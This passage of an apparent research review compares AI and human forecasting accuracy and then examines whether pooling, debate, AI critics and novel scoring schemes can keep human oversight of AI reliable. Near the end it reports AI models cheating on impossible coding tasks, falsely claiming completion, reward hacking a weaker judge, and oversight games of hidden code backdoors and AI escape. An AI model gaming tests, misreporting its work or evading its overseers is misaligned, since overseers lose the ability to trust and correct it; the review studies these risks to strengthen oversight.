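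The Cup also differs from the other two comparisons because its leaderboard ranks individual entrants, so an AI could finish above every person without beating their pooled forecast. The community's pooled forecast would usually be hard to beat, since it has been among the top ten on Metaculus's overall leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016.

### Parity with whom, and on which questions?

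A system that matches a good panel has probably passed most of the people on it, because a pooled forecast is usually more accurate than a typical member's. AI had passed most individual forecasters well before it matched the panels. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 37th out of 551 in the Cup in summer 2025, when the Pros were still far ahead of the bot team. In spring 2026, another of these bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, placing it in the top 3%.

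These rankings make the bots look better than they are, because many people answer a few questions and then stop, while bots keep answering. Among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions in spring, the bot still ranked 33rd, a little below the middle. A simple bot was therefore about as good as an ordinary committed forecaster, and the top-ranked specialised systems were better. By November, Alexander thought that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind those systems. Even most of Metaculus's Pros finished the summer season behind at least one bot.

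The evidence for parity comes almost entirely from questions with clear rules that resolved soon. In Metaculus's spring tournament, every question resolved by the end of May, less than five months after the first one opened. Good Judgment objected to the short horizon even when the Pros were winning. ForecastBench has some longer questions, but many can't be scored yet. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions in July 2024, and about a third of those questions were still missing from their score two years later. Cassi's system entered in May 2026, so its August score could include only questions that had resolved within about three months.

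A question's subject may matter as much as its horizon. Good Judgment argues that AI does best where data are plentiful and that people will keep an advantage where data are sparse and conditions are changing. It says that even some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really about data. That is true of some questions, but Metaculus's Pros and bots also forecast geopolitics, elections and law, and the bots' overall result would have been hard to achieve if they had done badly on all of these. But the Pros and bots shared only 99 questions, too few to measure the gap on each subject separately, so strength in one subject could hide weakness in another.

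Good Judgment also says that language models haven't equalled superforecasters on the questions its clients ask, though it admits that the sample is small. It has proposed an open contest with questions from public and private decision-makers, a range of time horizons and forecasts that both sides can update. Such a contest could test whether parity extends to the questions that people pay to have answered. Alexander thinks AI's performance is also still unknown on conditional questions, which are about how one event would change the chance of another.

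## What is gained by pooling AI forecasts, or by adding people to them?

Metaculus compared ten Pros with ten bots, so the near parity between them doesn't show how much either side gained from pooling. Metaculus measured the gain for the bots by repeating its spring 2026 comparison with teams of different sizes. It ranked the bots on questions the Pros had not answered, then formed teams from the best two, the best three and so on. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros. Teams of two to ten scored about −2, and the team of four did best. Larger teams did worse, until the scores levelled off at about 50 bots.

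Chance could explain the differences among the small teams, but very large teams clearly scored worse. Wilson reports that in summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.1, while the ten best together scored −0.26. On a question where the Pros gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, a score of −12.1 corresponds to a bot forecast of about 53%.

By contrast, removing the people with the lowest reputations made Metaculus's human crowd slightly less accurate. Weak bots may do more harm than weak human forecasters because so many of the bots are alike. In spring, 62 of the 173 bots were Metaculus's own. These ran different models on much the same prompt, which included a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. If that advice is wrong for a question, dozens of bots will probably err in the same direction. Taking the median limits the effect of a few bad forecasts, but it doesn't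 help when most of them are bad.

The best bots also do some pooling of their own. GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, combines several runs. The highest-placed open-source bot, nostreambot, takes the median of several models' forecasts, and includes Grok because its forecasts differ from the others'. Forecasts from bots like these therefore have less noise left for further pooling to remove.

### Why a different model can add more than a better one

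Aitchison and colleagues at the AI forecasting company Mantic studied which models to combine when a system can make only five forecasts per question. They used 113 yes/no questions from Metaculus's bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025 and five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that they had trained further on forecasting questions. They scored all 101 possible combinations of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. On their scale, a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

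The best team combined two forecasts from the specially trained model with one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. The researchers then removed each model in turn and looked for the best team without it. Removing Grok made the best team's score 1.7 points worse and removing the specially trained model made it 0.6 worse, but removing either Gemini or GPT-5 made it less than 0.1 worse. Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was hard to replace because its forecasts differed from the others'. Gemini and GPT-5 gave such similar forecasts that either could replace the other.

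These gains are small. A difference of 1.7 points on this scale equals about 1.2 points on Metaculus's head-to-head scale. The gains may also be overestimated, because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same 113 questions they scored it on, and they give no margins of error. But the models worked from research gathered in advance. If they were all given the same articles, their forecasts would have been more alike than those of bots that search separately, so combining separate bots might gain more.

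Adding similar models to a pool helps little because their errors are correlated. Spiro reported a correlation of 0.77 for three older models. By the formula for correlated errors, pooling an unlimited number of models at that correlation would reduce error only as much as pooling 1.3 independent ones.

Two weaker models that make different errors can sometimes match a stronger one when their forecasts are combined. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 70 models from ForecastBench, which they arranged into 16 overlapping groups. Each group had more than 1,000 questions that every member had answered. For every pair that excluded the group's strongest model, they used half of the questions to find the best weights for combining the two forecasts and the other half to test them. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest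 model.

That result overstates the benefit of pooling, because the researchers picked out the successful pairs after seeing the scores. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched or beat the strongest model, and only 6% did so with a simple average. Some questions also had several related parts, and the random split could put parts of the same question in both halves, which would make the weights seem to work better than they would on new questions.

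Comparing each pair with its own members is more informative. Of the weighted pairs, 96% did at least as well as both members, compared with 66% of the simple averages. The weights didn't have to add up to one, so they could also correct models that tended to forecast too high. But a control experiment showed that correcting individual models could not generally explain the gains. Larger teams helped little. With two models, 11 groups had a successful team, compared with 12 groups with three models and 11 with four or five.

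### Can a pool of language models match a market?

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) gave 15 language models questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and told them not to search the internet. On 208 questions, the models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.266 (on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better), twice the market's 0.132. The market's score was based on its prices at the beginning of August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended.

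On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the pool scored 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

The factor of two doesn't measure forecasting skill cleanly, though. About three-quarters of the 208 questions had resolved by August 2025. For those, the market's figure is its last price before the question closed, when traders had seen nearly all the relevant news, while the newest models might have read the answer during training. Three GPT models whose training data ended in September 2024 provide a fairer test, because only 27 of the questions had resolved by then. They scored between 0.33 and 0.35, well behind the market's prices on that date, which scored 0.20.

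An earlier experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues seems to contradict this. The median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from the pooled forecast of 925 volunteers on 31 questions. Douven argues that the volunteers were much easier to match than Manifold's market because they made their forecasts at a single point in time, whereas Manifold's traders choose questions they know about, return when there is news and react to one another. Thirty-one questions are also too few to reveal anything but a large gap.

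Douven then tried to improve the pooled forecast by learning a weight for each model from earlier questions. The best method scored 0.241 on the 94 later questions, compared with 0.313 for the simple average. It gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the pooled forecast. Models with unusual errors tended to get larger weights, positive or negative, while accurate models did not. Douven concludes that the method worked by exploiting differences between the models' errors.

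Much of the improvement may come from making forecasts less extreme. Douven found that a formula using only two models did almost as well, scoring 0.243. It subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the result to a forecast between 27% and 73%. Any overconfident pool would benefit from ruling out extreme forecasts. Neither score is much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

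Current forecasting systems search the news, so these results are weak evidence of how they would do against a market. Astral Codex Ten reported in July 2026 that the founder of one AI forecasting company claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Founders whose systems lost money had less reason to talk about it. A trader can also choose when to bet, so even a real profit shows only that a system found some mispriced contracts. On ForecastBench, where systems can't pick only the mispriced questions, none has a proven advantage over the market price.

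### When does adding a person help?

A person who is less accurate than an AI system can still improve its forecasts by making different mistakes. How different they must be follows from the equation for averaging. When two forecasters average their forecasts, each is half of the gap between them away from the average, so:

score of the average = mean of the two scores − (mean squared gap)/4

Suppose the AI has a Brier score of 0.10 (on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better) and the person has 0.12. The average of their forecasts scores 0.11, the mean of their two scores, minus a quarter of the mean squared gap between the forecasts. The average therefore beats the AI only if the subtracted amount is larger than 0.01, which requires a typical gap of more than 20 percentage points.

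Giving the person less weight makes the condition easier to meet. If the person's weight is w, the combined forecast scores:

(1 − w) × AI's score + w × person's score − w(1 − w) × mean squared gap

With a small enough weight, the person's forecast improves the combined score whenever the mean squared gap exceeds the difference between the two scores. In this example the difference is 0.02, so the typical gap must be more than about 14 points. The next table shows how much the person can add. Its last two columns use the best non-negative weight.

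| Typical gap (points) | Error correlation | Score of simple average | Best weight for the person | Score with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.108 | 0% | 0.100 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.104 | 6% | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.100 | 25% | 0.098 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.088 | 39% | 0.086 |

The person helps if the correlation between their errors and the AI's is lower than the AI's typical error divided by the person's, which is 0.91 here. This condition can be hard to meet because good forecasters' errors are usually highly correlated. For example, two forecasters who both score 0.10 and typically differ by ten percentage points have an error correlation of 0.95, and averaging their forecasts improves the score by only 2.5%.

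When two forecasters score exactly the same, averaging their forecasts beats both if they disagree at all, but the gain can be tiny. Under the log score, the average beats the mean of their two scores by at most about L²/8, where L is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. In Metaculus's spring comparison, the Pro and bot teams' scores on a single question typically differed by about 18 points, which corresponds to an L of 0.18 and a gain of at most about 0.4 points. The mean of the two teams' scores was about 0.6 points below the Pros' score, so averaging their forecasts would have left the combined team about level with the Pros alone.

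In the second quarter of 2025, the two teams disagreed much more, and averaging their forecasts could have gained up to 2.7 points over their mean score. But the bots trailed the Pros by 20 points, so even with that gain the average would have been about seven points worse than the Pros alone. Since then the bots have become accurate enough to be useful in an average, but their forecasts have become more like people's.

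This convergence may continue. Jeddi and colleagues, cited by Peng and colleagues, found that more accurate language models also make forecasts more closely correlated with pooled human forecasts. Some of this is unavoidable, because forecasters who get closer to the right answer also get closer to each other. Some of it could come from copying market prices, in which case averaging the AI's forecasts with the market's would count the same human judgments twice.

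### What happened when people and machines worked together

IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested human-machine teams before language models could forecast well. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one team's system in a trial that ran from April to November 2019. Organisers recruited 547 forecasters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the 398 questions covered subjects such as elections, disease and petrol prices in Nairobi. One group saw charts of past data where available. A second also saw a statistical model's forecast, and a third could adjust the model. A separate control group of 538 people had neither charts nor models.

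The best hybrid forecast scored 0.307 on the 0-to-2 scale, a 10% improvement on the control group's best score of 0.340. Applying the hybrid team's aggregation formula to the control group's forecasts produced about 31% of the improvement. Adding the hybrid team's own forecasters brought the total to 97%, and adding machine forecasts supplied the remaining 3%. The machine forecasts may also have helped indirectly, since about two-thirds of the hybrid team's forecasters could see a model's forecast on some questions.

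On questions where the team's strongest model was available, the pooled forecast of people who could see model forecasts was 6% better than that of people who couldn't. Adding the machine's forecast to the pool improved it by another 2% to 3%. None of these gains was statistically significant on its own. Seeing the model forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones, perhaps because people need some expertise to know when a model is wrong.

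The statistical models seemed promising to combine with human forecasts because the best one was nearly as accurate as the pooled human forecast, and the correlation between their scores on different questions was only 0.3. But the models also made a few terrible forecasts, some because of faulty data, and such errors lower the correlation without adding useful information. The models helped most clearly on questions that few people had answered. On questions with a suitable data series, the system gave a machine forecast the same weight as the forecasts of eight average people, which protected the pooled forecast when the researchers removed many of the human ones.

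Language models can give people more flexible help. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. They instructed one advanced assistant to forecast well and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. People with either one were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group whose older assistant gave no numerical forecasts. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. It is surprising that the flawed assistant helped at all. The study used only six questions, so the effects could be much larger or smaller on another set.

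An AI assistant can make people more accurate even if they would do better still by copying its answer. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did worse on tasks that involved making decisions than on tasks that involved creating something.

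In most of these experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Poor results could mean that the people knew nothing useful, or that they gave their own opinions too much weight. The table above shows how much too much weight can hurt. When the typical gap is 15 points, the best weight for the person's forecast is 6%, and giving both forecasts equal weight makes the AI's score about 4% worse.

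*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared predictions of which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. About 20 language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training made their predictions from the same short summaries before anyone knew the results. The researchers scored each predicted ranking by its correlation with the final one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, the best investor 0.45 and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. Combining Gemini with the best investor gave 0.67, worse than Gemini alone, which Csaszar and colleagues call an "augmentation trap".

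If two rankings have correlations of a and b with the outcome and c with each other, their average has a correlation with the outcome of about (a + b)/√(2 + 2c). For the average of Gemini's and the investor's rankings to reach 0.67, c must have been about 0.58, the top of the range that the researchers report between the investors and the best models. The average would have beaten Gemini only if c had been below about 0.29. Even the ideal weighting would barely have improved on Gemini, because the investor seems to have had hardly any insight that Gemini lacked.

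Combining Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.71, raised the score to 0.77. By the same formula, the two models' rankings had a correlation of about 0.77, so GPT-5 Mini's ranking was probably more similar to Gemini's than the investor's was. Adding GPT-5 Mini still helped more than adding the investor because it was nearly as accurate as Gemini, although the gain was too small to rule out chance.

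The contest is a harsh test of pooling, because the researchers identified the best model and the best investor after the results were known. Someone choosing in advance might have picked a worse model, and a pool would then have been safer. Most of the 870 comparisons between pairs of projects also got only one or two managers' opinions, because each manager judged just three. The managers' combined ranking did well on the choices that mattered most to an investor. Its top five projects raised 85% as much as the five that actually raised the most, while the best investor's top five raised 50%.

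None of these experiments tested superforecasters working with current AI. The people in the first two were mostly ordinary forecasters, and the machines were much weaker than those of 2026. The investors in the venture contest were specialists, but there were only three, and they could not use AI or look anything up.

### How far does the comparison with chess go?

Chess shows that people can keep adding value after a machine has beaten the best human player. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov describes a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won, although their opponents included grandmasters with computers. Kasparov credits the amateurs' skill at directing their machines. Today's chess programs, however, are so strong that a person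 who overrules one is usually making a mistake.

If forecasting followed the same course, parity in 2026 would begin a period in which mixed teams did best, and people would eventually stop improving the forecasts. Csaszar and colleagues compare their results with Deep Blue's victory but point out that chess is a single, well-defined game, while strategic decisions vary widely. It is also harder to tell when people have stopped helping in forecasting than in chess. Chess players can test a mixed team against a program over thousands of quick games, but a year of forecasting may produce only a few hundred scored questions.

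Forecasting teams, unlike chess teams, can also weight opinions. A chess team must choose one move, so it follows either the person or the program when they disagree. A forecasting team can give the person's forecast a weight of 10%, which limits the damage from bad judgment and still uses some of what the person knows. People can therefore remain useful in a forecasting pool even when they are too weak for a chess team to benefit from following them.

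The most important difference from chess is that a human forecaster may know something the AI can't find, such as what a minister said in private. That person could improve the forecast even if the AI reasons far better. But once the person tells the AI, the AI can itself work out what the fact implies, so the person contributes evidence rather than judgment.

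## Does the forecasting record carry over to overseeing AI?

Pooling improves human judgment by a limited amount, and most of the gain comes from the first ten or so people. AI systems keep improving, so the forecasting record suggests that pooling alone can keep human overseers level with AI only for a limited time. In forecasting, that time was perhaps a year. A simple bot was already beating most individual entrants in summer 2025, and the best bots almost drew level with the Pros about a year later.

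The first step holds for averaging the opinions of similar people, but applies less to methods that let people combine their evidence. The second step may apply even more strongly to oversight than to forecasting. Chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be, so on many questions AI may never get far ahead of a good panel. But whether a program contains a bug doesn't depend on chance, and an AI system could become far better than people at finding bugs or hiding them. The conclusion also assumes that overseers must be as good as the AI at the same task, but often they only have to check its work.

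### When is checking easier than matching?

Checking a proof by computer can be far easier than finding it. The author writes every step in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, but they took only a day to confirm Alpöge and Claude's proof by computer. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this is a small task compared with following the proof. Pooling a thousand mathematicians' opinions would add almost nothing to the computer's result.

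Few oversight decisions can be checked this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, whose results experts can verify, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus, but the dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

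Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that judging whether a new AI system is safe involves several tasks of this kind. Researchers can't safely give the system an opportunity to cause a disaster to see whether it would, so they run substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and must then judge how much the results prove. A large panel could share the same mistaken view, just as most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until new experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. A developer that wrongly deploys a dangerous system may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

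### Splitting the task into pieces people can check

Task-splitting, AI critics and debate are all attempts to turn one hard judgment into smaller checks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) cites a 2021 project on summarising books as an early success for task-splitting. A model summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. A person could check each summary against the short text it came from without reading the whole book.

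Early results on AI help were also encouraging. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who could question an unreliable AI assistant through chat did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without help.

A much larger test in 2026 was less encouraging. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports 35,613 judgments by 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether a plan was unsafe or an answer deceptive. Groups of three voted on each question and, without help, were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78% of the time.

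In the task-splitting condition, Google's Gemini divided each question into parts, answered the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The groups' overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong alone fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, because the help made people's errors more like Gemini's. Always choosing correctly between trusting the people and trusting Gemini would have given 76.6% accuracy with unaided people, but only about 71% with assisted ones. On one set of questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly approving its answers.

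Showing people a list of up to three possible answers with reasons had a similar effect, cutting their accuracy on questions Sonnet got wrong from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison between conditions was observational, so the help itself may not account for the whole drop. But Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave AI help to people checking facts. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. An overseer who might catch the AI's mistakes should probably look at the evidence before the AI's answer.

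People can judge every piece correctly and still combine the pieces badly. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. Now suppose all three depend on one assumption that is false 5% of the time, and that they all fail when it is false. If each test still misses 10% of flaws overall, the chance that all three miss is about 5%, or 50 times as high. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing schemes for task-splitting and debate have no good solution to this problem. The same problem limits the value of a crowd whose members share their errors.

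### Do AI critics and debates help?

A critic is an AI system that looks for faults in another system's work. Averaging opinions dilutes a discovery that only one reviewer has made. Critics can avoid this problem, because one critic that finds a real error can be enough. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93.

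All seven errors that every reviewer missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. More reviewers with the same blind spot would probably have missed them too. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms, which increase along with discoveries as reviewers are added. If ten reviewers each independently raise a false alarm on 5% of sound papers, at least one of them will object to about 40% of sound papers. Someone then has to check the objections, so the method works best when errors are easy to confirm once pointed out.

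In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose when the opponent is equally capable. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a version in which one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. They compared this with "consultancy", in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles for which the researchers knew the right answers.

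Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In one of these three, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the model it was judging could solve 62.5%. The critic still raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 14 percentage points, so a judge can benefit from a critic even when it is much less capable than the model it judges.

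In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement in any pair, so most of the benefit came from a single critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests testing, before relying on a critic, whether it spots errors better than the judge and whether the judge checks what it says.

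Debate can also make a judge harder to fool during training. When a model trains on a weaker judge's approval, it can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model. Without a critic, the judge's approval rose while the model's answers got worse. Adding a critic that was rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong kept the judge reliable for much longer.

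The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers, which would not exist for most oversight problems, gave 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy the model lost by learning from a fallible judge. But the critic could also exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated faults.

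The best evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Judges chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a mistaken view of the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser did not improve. Guessing would give 50%, so debate moved judges from below chance to only slightly above it.

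Carro and colleagues then regrouped the judgments to see how well voting would have done. After the debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%, up from 43% and 46% for the same groups before it. Most of this improvement came from the debate, since the average individual in the combined data was already right about 61% of the time after it. Pooling added between one and four points, and discussion among the judges added nothing.

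Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, though they made up only about a quarter of the total. An organiser could accept those judgments and send the rest for closer review.

Panels of AI judges gained even less. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. Outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong if the whole panel was copies of one model, but less often if the judges were different models. As with forecasts, a panel benefits more from different models than from extra copies of the same one.

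### What happens as the gap grows?

The judges in these experiments were only moderately weaker than the systems they supervised. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes with the size of the gap. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

chance that the weaker player wins = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400))

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often a weaker overseer would succeed against an AI model rated 400 Elo points higher. In a single Elo-rated game, a gap that size gives the weaker player a 9% chance of winning. The estimates are based on four games played by AI models, in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They allow oversight to work in stages, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one.

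| Game | The overseer's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault that another AI put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate appears to have by far the highest success rate, but a judge who guessed would succeed 50% of the time, while guessing almost never works in the other games. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

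The details are somewhat more hopeful, since more capable judges did better in debates and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the programming game, smarter attackers succeeded more often because their hidden faults were more likely to work, not because they hid them better. All the players were AI models following instructions to deceive or detect, so we can't infer from the percentages how a human panel would do against a system with its own reasons to deceive. But they do suggest that checking a system becomes harder as the capability gap between it and its overseer grows, even if checking remains easier than matching the system's abilities.

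### Judgments that nobody can average or score

A panel can average its members' probabilities, but not their plans or programs. Joining half of one working program to half of another usually produces nothing useful. If some engineers want to shut down a faulty server and others want to leave it running, there is no sensible midpoint. The panel can instead estimate the probability that each option will work, average those estimates and choose the best option. But somebody must first think of a good option, and averaging doesn't help with that.

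A harder problem is that many oversight questions never resolve. The Good Judgment Project's largest gains came from identifying good forecasters, which required a long list of questions with known answers. An overseer who approves a research plan may never learn whether a better one existed. Researchers have proposed several ways to score judgments without waiting for an outcome.

The simplest method is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions such as how many lives a policy would save. An organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups and scores each person by how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If you expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, your best guess about their answer is also your best guess about the truth.

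They tested the idea on ten questions whose answers would be known within a month, such as the price of oil. They told about a third of the 1,284 participants that they would be scored against the outcome, and another third that they would be scored on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). The rest received no scores. On the study's main scale, where lower is better, the typical person's error was −0.53 with scoring by outcome, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with no scoring. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, scoring by outcome was slightly better.

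This shows that people will work about as hard to match a respected panel as to match reality. But as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out, the experiment differed from reciprocal scoring as proposed, because participants predicted the superforecasters' forecasts rather than one another's. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved, so an organiser would have no such panel for a kind of question that has never resolved.

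Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using knowledge that others lack. Karger and colleagues reply that a large group will usually find any important fact. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance, the whole group will miss it 61% of the time, and someone who knows it will score better by ignoring it. The most important fact in an oversight decision may well be one that a single careful reviewer noticed.

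A self-resolving market tries to solve this by letting information build up. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, forecasters report one at a time and can see all earlier forecasts. After each report, the market closes with some fixed probability. The final forecast then stands in for the outcome. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else earns:

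payment = f × ln(new/old) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − new)/(1 − old))

Here f is the final forecast, "old" is the forecast before a person changes it and "new" is the forecast after. Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80%, but loses 0.17 if it is 40%. If everyone repeats the starting forecast, nobody earns anything.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters share the same starting beliefs, reason perfectly and have evidence that is independent given the outcome. If they all rely on one faulty report, the final forecast will repeat the report's error, and the market will pay them for agreeing with that forecast.

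*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a related idea to AI systems. A small model predicts one system's answer, first without help and then after seeing another system's answer. The second system earns points if its answer improves the prediction. An honest, informative answer should help more than a deceptive one, because other honest answers depend on the same facts. The method worked even when the small model was less than a hundredth the size of the systems it scored. AI judges that graded the answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

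The method is promising because the scorer doesn't need to understand the subject as well as the systems it scores. But, as with peer scoring of forecasters, systems that learned the same falsehood from the same data could earn points by helping to predict one another's mistakes.

### What if the AI influences its judges?

Overseeing an AI system differs from forecasting an election because the system may have learned to win its overseers' approval. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave those they don't. Some misreporting is already common. They cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task. Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but this may change as the work becomes harder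 to check.

Persuasion is especially damaging to a panel because it can push every member in the same direction. If a persuasive answer raised the correlation between judges' errors from 0.3 to 0.9, an unlimited crowd would be worth only 1.1 independent judges instead of 3.3. An organiser could reduce the effect by showing different evidence to different judges, or by asking some to reach a view before seeing the AI's argument.

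Prediction markets have some protection against manipulation, because a trader who pushes a price away from the truth gives others a chance to profit. If an event has a 50% chance, pushing its price from 50% to 90% on the Good Judgment Project's automated market maker costs about $40,200. The shares bought are worth $27,500 on average, so the expected loss is about $12,800. Traders who recognise the mistake can expect to gain the same amount by moving the price back.

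This protection requires traders who know better and have enough money to act, and an outcome that the manipulator can't control. In a self-resolving market, someone who misled the final forecaster would change the standard that determines everyone's payment. Srinivasan and colleagues guard against this by putting several other people between a forecaster and the person who sets that forecaster's payment, but those people must bring independent evidence. An AI system that supplied evidence to all of them could defeat that safeguard without trading.

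### Forecasts that bear on a decision

An overseer needs to know how a decision would change what happens. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because the forecasts don't show this. A manager who knows that the chance of an accident is 20% still has little idea whether an extra month of testing would reduce it. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions about how likely an event is if someone takes a particular action.

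A conditional forecast can still be misleading. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a government is most likely to require masks when a disease is killing many people, so forecasters might rightly expect more deaths if it requires masks, even if they are sure that masks save lives.

The same problem could make an AI system look safer than it is. Suppose half of new models are sound, with a 1% chance of a serious incident, and half are flawed, with a 10% chance. After testing, a company deploys 90% of the sound models and 10% of the flawed ones. If the company deploys a model, the chance of an incident is then 1.9%. But if it skipped the tests and deployed every model, the chance would be 5.5%. A manager who took the 1.9% as a reason to skip the tests would be accepting nearly three times the risk they expected.

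Karger and colleagues' solution is to ask what would happen if someone took the action immediately and everything else stayed the same. They used this wording when two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe the same country both with and without a policy, so the researchers had to use reciprocal scoring.

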